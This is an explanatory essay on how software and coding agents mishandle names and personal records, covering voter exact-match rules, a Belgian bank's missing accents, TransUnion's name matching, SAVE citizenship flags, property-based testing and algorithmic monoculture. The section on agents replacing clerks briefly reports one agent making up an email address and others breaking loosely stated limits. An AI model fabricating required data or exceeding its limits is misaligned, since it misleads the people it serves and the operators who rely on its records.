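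A value can also be valid in general but wrong for the task. A shop that delivers only within the United States is right to refuse an address in Jakarta, so counting that refusal as a false rejection would be a mistake.

### Property-based tests

Instead of listing values by hand, a programmer can state a rule that should hold for all of them and have the computer search for an exception. This is property-based testing. In Python, the usual tool is a library called Hypothesis:

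```python
from hypothesis import example, given, strategies as st

@given(st.text(min_size=1))
@example("Sukarno")
@example("Marcel·la Puig")
def test_name_is_stored_as_typed(name):
    person_id = sign_up(full_name=name)
    assert load_person(person_id).full_name == name
```

The property is that the program stores each name exactly as the user typed it. Hypothesis tries the two named examples and then generates many other strings, so it is good at finding names that the program changes without reporting an error. It searches for exceptions, as people did when they compiled the falsehoods lists, but much faster.

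Hypothesis generates strings without any rules for what counts as a name, so some consist only of spaces or invisible control characters, which a form may be right to refuse. A programmer tired of these failures might restrict the generator to the letters A to Z. The test would then pass for a form that accepts only letters, because the test now contains the same false assumption. Hypothesis also simplifies each failing input before reporting it. Unless the test includes specific names as examples, Hypothesis would probably report that the letters-only form rejects "0", which a programmer could reasonably dismiss because it isn't a realistic name.

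Agents can write such tests too. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 read 100 Python packages, work out properties the code should have, and test them. It produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. Two researchers from the team reviewed 50 of the better-scoring reports and judged 56% valid. The agent found real bugs in well-known software, including NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work.

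One of its reports shows how a tester can hold a false assumption. The agent tested whether a date library's `easter()` function always returns a Sunday, and found years in which it didn't. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can return dates in the older Julian calendar, which don't fall on Sundays when a program reads them as modern calendar dates. Even experts can disagree about what counts as a bug. The two reviewers' agreement before they discussed their differences was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

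To limit false alarms, Maaz and colleagues told the agent to test only properties explicitly claimed for the code. That is sensible, but the agent would then have no reason to try Sukarno on a form whose documentation never mentions single names. A team can give it a reason by documenting the claim, for example "`full_name` accepts any name and returns it exactly as typed".

### What maintainers would accept

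A maintainer, the person responsible for a software project, can also judge whether an agent handled unstated requirements well. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a benchmark based on this idea. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain and criteria for whether they would accept the result, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blocking, which means a solution that fails any one of them scores zero.

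One group of criteria measures what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting conditions that the prompt doesn't state but that an agent can be expected to infer from the instructions and the existing code. For example, when a prompt describes a bug in one part of a program, a thorough agent also fixes the same bug in a similar part. An agent asked to make a form accept the name O'Brien needs to be thorough in the same way, because the server may have its own check. At the launch in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 45.5%, and in November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores combine thoroughness with correctness and design, so they don't show how often agents miss an exception.

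Maintainers are a good authority on their own projects, but they can share the assumptions in the code. If a project already has first-name and last-name columns, its maintainer may well accept a new form that requires both. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* also lists "scope discipline" among the criteria, so an agent that redesigned the name columns when asked only for a form could lose marks. The agent would do better to build the form and point out the problem.

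Other benchmarks cover parts of the subject. CivilTime-Bench tests clock arithmetic, the τ benchmarks test customer service, and CoRE tests record cleaning. None of these takes its cases from the falsehoods lists, and neither does either version of FrontierCode. A company that wants to know how its agent handles a one-word name like Sukarno will probably have to write the test itself. It can start with about 30 values and run them through every form the agent builds.

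## What happens to people whose details do not fit

A person whose details a system mishandles may lose a loan or a place on the electoral roll. A system can harm people by refusing a valid value, altering it, treating two people as one, or treating one person as two. Lawsuits and official checks have documented all four. In the main case of each, ordinary software applied rules that people had written, without a language model. These cases show how false assumptions harm people, but evidence about agents has to come from tests.

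### Georgia's "exact match" rule

Under a policy called "exact match", the US state of Georgia compared voter registrations with other government databases. Fair Fight Action, which sued the state, objects in *Fighting Back for Voters* that the state could flag a voter over a single hyphen, apostrophe or space. In another lawsuit, civil rights groups sought to make the state register applicants whose registrations were "pending" after a failed match, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Georgia Coalition for the Peoples’ Agenda v. Kemp*.

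If a name, a date of birth and a licence number each have a 1% chance of a typing error, about 3% of valid voter applications will fail the match against the state's driver records. But if one of the databases drops hyphens, every voter with a hyphenated surname will fail. For example, Graham-Cumming would not match GRAHAMCUMMING.

Georgia also put people on the pending list if its driver records showed them as noncitizens. They then had to prove their citizenship, as a federal court explained in *Order Denying Defendants Motion for Summary Judgment* (2020). Poll managers and state and county election offices could all accept the proof.

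In 2022 a federal judge ruled that exact match violated neither the Constitution nor the Voting Rights Act, WSB Radio reported, so the complaint about hyphens comes from the side that lost. The state could still easily improve the rule by ignoring punctuation when it compares names and relying on the licence number to tell O'Hara from Ohara.

### A bank that could not write é

In February 2018 a customer of a Belgian bank complained that the bank printed his name in capitals on cheques, transfer forms and cards, with a plain E in place of his é. The bank replied that its customer system, which dated from 1995, couldn't store accents. The system used EBCDIC, a character encoding that IBM developed in the 1960s. Belgium's data protection authority ordered the bank to correct the name, and the bank appealed.

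The bank lost in October 2019, when the Brussels Court of Appeal rejected its arguments in Hof van beroep Brussel's *2019/AR/1006* (2019). The bank said that capitals don't need accents, but the court held that the rules of language don't govern names. Even if the customer left the accent out of his own email address, the bank had no right to leave it out of his name. The court also didn't accept the cost of changing the software as an excuse. The customer didn't have to show that the misspelling had harmed him, because the right to correction is a fundamental right.

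The title of a 2021 blog post about the case, *EBCDIC is incompatible with GDPR* (the European Union's data protection law), slightly overstates the encoding's limits. EBCDIC had gained accented letters by the time of the case, but the bank had not added them to its customer system.

Correcting the name took another two years. According to Autorité de protection des données' *Décision quant au fond 141/2021* (2021), the bank had to consider about 150 applications and databases. It had planned to add accents while merging its systems with those of its Dutch sister company, but the project proved too ambitious. Accents worked in November 2021, three years and nine months after the first complaint. Bank cards still lacked them because the worldwide card standard leaves them out. The authority did not penalise the bank over the accents, but fined it €75,000 because its data protection officer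 had a conflict of interest.

The bank argued that so much work was unreasonable when very few customers had asked for it. The authority replied that the change would help everyone with an accented name, including people who never complain. The expense came largely from the many systems built around the old one. A coding agent that builds a letters-only name column today could leave its owner with a similar bill in twenty years.

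### A car buyer and a list of terrorists

Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car on credit in California in 2011. The dealership told him he couldn't because his name was on the government's "terrorist list", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled as* (2021). He was a different man whose name was similar to one on the list.

The alert came from TransUnion, one of the three largest American credit agencies. It compared people's names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software used only first and last names, so it produced many false matches, as the Supreme Court explained in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. According to a lower court's opinion included in TransUnion's Supreme Court filing (TransUnion, 2020), the company could have run more accurate searches. Another court had told the company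 in 2010 that relying on names alone broke the law on credit reports.

The lawsuit covered 8,185 people with these alerts in their files. If the list had given everyone's full date of birth, checking it along with the name would probably have left at most one false match among them. This assumes that adults have about 20,000 possible birth dates, which gives each person roughly a 1 in 20,000 chance of sharing one with a namesake on the list.

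A jury awarded $60 million, which an appeal court cut to $40 million. The Supreme Court overturned the award in 2021. As JD Supra explains, TransUnion had sent businesses reports containing the alert for only 1,853 of the 8,185 people. The court held that only those 1,853 had suffered a concrete harm and could sue. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files, but no business had seen it. The Belgian customer had an easier task because he wanted a corrected spelling rather than money and didn't have to prove any harm.

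Mermin, Gentes and Pottenger (2021) argued in a brief to the court that matching people by name alone harms people of colour most. This is plausible where many members of a group share a few surnames, because chance matches are then more common.

Most mix-ups are less serious. The National Law Review describes a man who received a company's marketing because he had the same name as one of its customers. He asked how the company had got his data but never received a clear answer.

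### Citizens with outdated Social Security records

The US government created a system called SAVE about 40 years ago to check whether immigrants could receive public benefits. In May 2025 the Department of Homeland Security connected it to Social Security records and let states upload their entire voter rolls. By September 2026 SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, according to government figures in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

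Some of them were citizens. *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) explains how this happened. A state uploads each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number, and the system looks up a citizenship code in the Social Security file. Many immigrants get their number years before they become citizens, and they don't have to report the change until they ask for a new card or claim a benefit, so the file may still list them as noncitizens.

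DHS has better records of who has become a citizen, but searching them requires an immigration number, which election offices usually don't have. If the Social Security file doesn't contain the number either, the search stops, and the government fails to connect its old and new records for the same person. Internal DHS documents from 2025 had warned that the Social Security data could cause "incomplete or false results".

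In a joint investigation with ProPublica, The Texas Tribune (2026) compared the first lists of flagged voters with what officials found later.

| County | Flagged at first | Later findings |
|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 133 left on the revised list |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 33 left on the revised list |
| Travis County, Texas | 97 | 11 had already proved their citizenship to another state agency |
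| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 12 proved their citizenship, 14 had stated on their forms that they weren't citizens, and 58 remained unclear |
| Moore County, Texas | 11 | 6 were citizens |

In the 97 Texas counties that had checked their lists and shared the results, more than 5% of flagged voters were citizens. The true share is probably higher, because some people who never answered their county's letter may also be citizens. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in July that hundreds of flagged voters had registered through an agency that requires proof of citizenship and keeps copies. For Travis County, The Washington Times (2026) cites testimony that a quarter of flagged voters had already proved their citizenship, well above the earlier count of 11 in 97.

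SAVE also found real errors. Election workers in Denton County had registered the 14 people despite their answers. But when nearly everyone on a list is eligible, even a very accurate check can produce many false alarms. If SAVE wrongly flagged one citizen in 10,000, that would be about 6,500 of the 65 million voters, or nearly a quarter of everyone it flagged.

Texas gave voters flagged by the SAVE system 30 days to prove their citizenship. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) described Anthony Nel as an eligible voter whom the system had wrongly flagged. He lost his registration, and another citizen lost hers without knowing it. In June 2026 a federal judge blocked the expanded system for breaking privacy law. The Supreme Court let it resume in September while the case continues, saying the ban also prevented lawful checks of individual voters. Three justices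 dissented and criticised the majority for ignoring the possible harm to recently naturalised citizens.

Texas had made a similar mistake before. In 2019 it announced that 95,000 registered voters might be noncitizens, but many were naturalised citizens with outdated records, as The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. The state settled the lawsuit that followed.

### When an agent replaces a clerk

Missouri told its counties to temporarily stop flagged voters from voting, but some kept their vote because a clerk knew the list was wrong about them. Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, looked up the second person on her list and found a staff member's initials on his form, because her office had helped him register at his naturalisation ceremony. Clerks in other counties recognised neighbours and colleagues. The election board in the city of St. Louis left everyone's status unchanged on its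 lawyer's advice.

Some officials did not use this freedom. Denton County's elections administrator followed the state's instructions and removed everyone who missed the deadline, although he feared that some were eligible. Whether a voter was removed could therefore depend on the county. An agent would probably treat people more consistently, but it can't recognise a neighbour, and few employers would let it ignore an instruction from the state.

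An agent is also limited to the tools its employer gives it. In the τ-Voice calls, agents that couldn't find a caller's account couldn't continue. A shop assistant might look through recent orders to find the account of a man whose only name is Sukarno, but an agent without a tool for that can only transfer him to somebody who has one.

Unlike a fixed web form, an agent can also make up required information or break limits. One of the τ-Voice agents made up an email address to search with, and the agents that Huang and colleagues tested often broke limits that their instructions had left out or stated vaguely.

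A workaround can replace one kind of harm with another. If a form requires a surname and an agent enters "Sukarno Sukarno" for a man whose only name is Sukarno, he gets his account, but under the wrong name. When he later shows his passport, a stricter system may treat him and the account holder as two different people.

This flexibility can also help. In Texas, several county officials hadn't thought to ask the state agency that keeps copies of people's citizenship documents. An agent with access to those documents could have checked every flagged voter before anyone sent a letter.

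It would be reasonable to let an agent clear people on its own but not act against them. If it finds a passport on file, it can clear the voter. If it finds nothing, it passes the case to staff, and the voter stays registered in the meantime. An agent that can only decide in people's favour might attract fraud, so the evidence should come from a record that the person can't edit.

Human review is practical when flags are rare. At 15 minutes each, reviewing all 28,635 flagged voters would take about 7,200 hours, or roughly a year's work for four people. But somebody has to be responsible for the review, and an agent would give officials one more party to blame. The DHS official in charge of SAVE said it was up to the states to decide what to do with the results. The Texas secretary of state's office said it wasn't an investigative agency and sent the lists to the counties.

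### Rights to correction and human review

The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, to correct errors without undue delay, and normally to answer a request for correction within a month. It also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it permits such decisions because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. This rule would probably cover an agent that refused a loan on its own, but it is less clear whether it would cover a form that rejects a surname, since the applicant never gets as far as a decision.

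American law is more piecemeal. The Privacy Act requires federal agencies to keep records accurate enough to be fair to the people in them, and gives people ways to correct errors. The judge in the SAVE case found that the system broke the Act's rules on disclosure and public notice, so she didn't need to rule on accuracy. The Act also generally requires an agency to verify a computer match independently, and to let the person contest it, before stopping federal benefit payments. Credit agencies have a separate duty to use reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate.

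A right to correction is of little use to people who don't know about the error. The Belgian customer could see the missing accent on his cheques, but someone with a false alert in a credit file may not find out until a lender refuses them. A company whose agent handles records can help by sending each customer a copy of what the agent stored and contact details for a human reviewer. The reviewer needs to see the customer's original entry and have the authority to change the record.

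## When many systems share one assumption

If one bank's form rejects someone, they can usually apply to another bank. That only helps if the second bank's form was built on a different assumption, which becomes less likely as more companies build their forms with the same few models.

### Five applications by one person

Suppose Sukarno applies to five services, and each has a 30% chance of requiring a surname. If the five decided independently, the chance that all five refuse him is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If all five inherited the choice from one model, the chance is 30%, because the model requires a surname either everywhere or nowhere. The expected number of refusals is 1.5 in both cases, so anyone who looked only at the average number of refusals would see no difference.

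In an intermediate case, each service has a probability s of having used the shared model and otherwise decides alone. The chance that all five refuse is then:

0.3 × (s + 0.3(1 − s))^5 + 0.7 × (0.3(1 − s))^5

The first term covers the case where the shared model requires a surname, and the second covers the case where it doesn't. The middle row of the table uses s = 0.5.

| How the services choose | Expected refusals | At least one refusal | All five refuse |
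|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1.5 | 83% | 0.24% |
| Each has an even chance of using the shared model | 1.5 | 69% | 3.5% |
| All use the shared model | 1.5 | 30% | 30% |

Sharing makes Sukarno less likely to be refused even once. That helps if the first refusal does the most harm, but for something like a bank account, most of the harm comes from the last refusal, which leaves him without one. Suppose each refusal wastes an hour and having no account is as bad as losing 500 hours. His expected loss is about 2.7 hours if the services choose independently and about 152 hours if they share one choice. For newsletters, the two figures would be nearly the same because going without one does little harm.

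Real services probably fall somewhere in between, since even a single model doesn't build the same form every time.

### Research on shared algorithms

Economists and computer scientists call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next candidate on the same list, with the same mistakes, whereas its own evaluator would have ranked the candidates independently.

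Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on the rankings of candidates, using the same hiring algorithm can be the better choice for each of two firms whatever the other does, even though they would hire better people overall if both used humans. But the proof concerns firms that compete for the same candidates, and companies don't compete in that way when they design sign-up forms.

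*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studies the problem from the applicant's side. Its measure divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if failures were independent, so a value of 1 means no more overlap than chance. In Sukarno's example, the value is about 14 in the intermediate case and 123 when all five services share one choice.

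In one study, researchers trained prediction programs on loan and census data. Programs that learned from the same records generally failed the same people more often than programs that learned from separate samples, although their accuracy was almost identical. The overlap was greater for individuals than for racial groups, so a check of group averages could miss it. Sharing a model had mixed effects, and the failures of image classifiers built on the shared model CLIP overlapped less than those of classifiers trained from scratch. Building systems on the same model therefore doesn't guarantee that they will fail in the same cases.

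*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real decisions. It analyses about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications with algorithms that scored how applicants played online games. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. With independent decisions and the average rejection rate of 42%, that figure would be about 3%. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, again more than the researchers' baseline for independent decisions.

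They compared this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American employers, where rejections overlapped about as much as they would by chance. That comparison probably exaggerates the vendor's effect, because the earlier researchers made their invented applicants about equally appealing, whereas some real applicants would do badly on any sensible test.

In a more encouraging simulation from the same study, the vendor ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But applicants who chose among a more realistic set of jobs needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. They would have needed 10 if the decisions had been independent.

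### Different language models make similar mistakes

A company could try to avoid a shared fault by choosing a different model from its competitors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much difference that makes. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models were more likely to agree when they were both wrong, even if they came from different companies.

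Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of these rejections may have been justified, since the firms all used the same job description and some applicants were presumably unsuitable.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, a 2026 study of forecasting questions, reports that the correlation between errors was 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for different models. In the formula above, the correlation between two services is s², so 0.40 means s is about 0.63. All five services would then refuse Sukarno about 7% of the time, far less than 30% but nearly 30 times the figure for independent services. Nobody appears to have measured this correlation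 for sign-up forms.

### How alike is the code that agents write?

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment testing whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave coding agents the original specification, for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Five agent systems running 23 models produced 48 Python, Rust and Pascal programs that passed an initial screening. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

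Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in every language and in several agent systems. Still, 27 of the 48 programs never failed.

Programs seem more likely to fail together on unusual inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems in five languages. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance, and on edge cases 72% did. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, but mixing models helped somewhat. Many of the models were small or old, and the edge cases were inputs such as the largest one permitted, not unusual names.

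Other studies disagree about how far models share their faults. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical tasks and found only three weaknesses unique to one model. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) examined 86,726 compilation and runtime errors from seven models and found error patterns that differed substantially between models. The security result is probably more relevant to names, because requiring a surname, like leaving a security hole, doesn't stop a program from running.

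The most useful study for predicting which choices will converge is about a trivial choice, the "seed" that programs using random numbers often start from. A seed is an arbitrary value that makes the results repeatable, and many programmers choose 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined 61,565 programs that people submitted to contests on the website Kaggle. Among programs with a seed, the share that used 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 to 92% in May 2026.

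The wording of the programs also became more alike, especially variable names and routine steps such as loading data, but the contestants' overall approaches to the problems did not become more alike. Burtch's explanation is that people specify the approach and leave the rest to the model. Almost everybody lets the model decide whether a surname column may be empty, so that choice will probably become more uniform, as the seed did. Sign-up forms also lack the reward for being different that Kaggle gives its contestants.

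*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) compared functions within each of 50 long-lived open-source projects and found no general rise in similarity between 2021 and 2026. Similarity fell on two of three measures in the Java projects and didn't change significantly in the Python projects. Because the study compared functions only within projects, its results can't show whether two companies' forms have become more alike.

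### How much code agents write, and which agents

Public code gives a rough idea of the scale. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) tracks pull requests (proposed changes to a project) on the code-hosting site GitHub. In a sample of 1,990 recent public pull requests at the end of November, 17.8% carried an agent's mark. A broader count for October, across 32 programming languages, gave 30.1%. Both are minimum figures because many tools leave no mark.

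Coding agents are more common in new projects than in old ones, according to *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026). This matters because somebody chooses the database columns for names when a project is new.

Claude Code accounts for 83% of the 225.8 million contributions that Amplifying attributes to agents. If 83% of services also used one model that always made the same choice about surnames, the formula would give a 16% chance that all five refuse Sukarno.

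The true concentration is less certain than that percentage suggests. The total mixes pull requests with commits, which are single saved changes, and Codex, OpenAI's agent, doesn't sign its commits. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* lists 10.9 million weekly downloads for Codex and 8.2 million for Claude Code through one common channel, although Claude Code's maker now recommends a different way to install it. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (January 2026) put Claude, Codex, Cursor and Copilot together at over 80% of adoption. None of these figures covers private code, where most companies keep their sign-up forms. An agent can also run different models, or different versions of one model, with different defaults.

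### Human programmers also copied each other

The independent case in Sukarno's example was never realistic, because programmers learned from the same tutorials and reused the same libraries. The first-name and last-name columns that McKenzie criticised in 2010 were already common, and people habitually used 42 as a seed before any model learned to. In the 1986 experiment, 27 people wrote their programs without communicating, yet the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict.

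If nearly every human-built form already required a surname, agents that did the same would add little harm. They make things worse where human practice was divided, as it was with the seed. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compares human analysts with agents in social science. Similar shares of their statistical models had an exact duplicate (32% for humans, 35% for Claude Code and 26% for Codex). But the largest set of identical models had 3 members for humans, 18 for Claude Code and 17 for Codex.

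A shared default can also be better than the human habits it replaces. Suppose all five services use the same model, which has a 5% chance of requiring surnames. Sukarno's expected refusals fall from 1.5 to 0.25. But his chance of being refused by all five is still 5%, about 20 times what it would be with five independent services that each had a 30% chance of refusing him.

Philosophers have also questioned whether monoculture excludes more people. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether or not the firms rank them with the same algorithm, though sharing an algorithm may change which ten. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), another analysis of hiring, proves a limit on how much overall welfare a market can lose when firms follow shared advice.

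These arguments work for jobs because the number of places is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm instead hired anyone above a fixed score, a shared algorithm would leave more people out. A sign-up form is like the second case, because a bank that turns Sukarno away doesn't give his account to somebody else.

### Correcting the model

One advantage of a shared fault is that it can be fixed in one place. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to detect, because all the outcomes trace back to it. If a model's maker found that the model required surnames by default and changed this, thousands of later forms would improve, even if their owners didn't know about the problem.

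Somebody has to notice the fault before it can be corrected, though. The model's maker doesn't see the people the forms reject, so it would have to test for the fault deliberately. Companies also have to switch to the corrected version, and some keep an older model because it is cheaper or because they have already tested it.

The main limit is that correcting a model doesn't change code already in use. Suppose agents build 1,000 forms a month, 30% of them require a surname, and the maker corrects the model after two years. About 7,200 faulty forms stay in use until somebody repairs or replaces them. An operations agent is easier to correct because it runs the model on every call. Once a company switches to a new version, any improvements or new faults affect the next caller, although a correction won't help if the database still requires a last name.

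Improving models in general may not fix the errors they share. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that better models did little to reduce the number of cases that every system got wrong. The systems studied were commercial machine-learning systems that predate current language models, and their makers weren't trying to help any particular group. Developers would have a better chance of fixing surname errors if they worked on them specifically.

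### Repairing old systems cheaply

Agents could also repair the faulty forms that remain after a model is corrected. The Belgian bank took years to add one customer's é to its systems. An agent could search that much code in far less time, and repairs that once cost too much to make for a handful of customers might become affordable. There is some evidence that agents don't generally harm old projects. In the projects that Marchezan and colleagues studied, the density of "code smells", signs of code that is hard to maintain, was 7% lower after agents arrived than in 2021.

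Even when a repair takes little work, an owner has to ask for it and the agent needs access to every connected system. An agent can restore an accent that the database never stored only if the customer supplies it or another record has it. Somebody should also check the result, but in a sample of 268 agent-written changes that significant public projects had accepted, Amplifying found that only 44% had a human reviewer.

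Repairs can help Sukarno even if they don't reach every service. Suppose the five services all share the model's choice, and each owner then has an even chance of repairing a faulty form, independently of the others. The chance that all five services refuse him falls from 30% to 0.3 × 0.5^5, or about 0.9%. If each owner has only a 10% chance of making the repair, it falls to about 18%. But if all five owners ask the same agent to look for faults, and it doesn't recognise a required surname as a fault, the chance stays at 30%.
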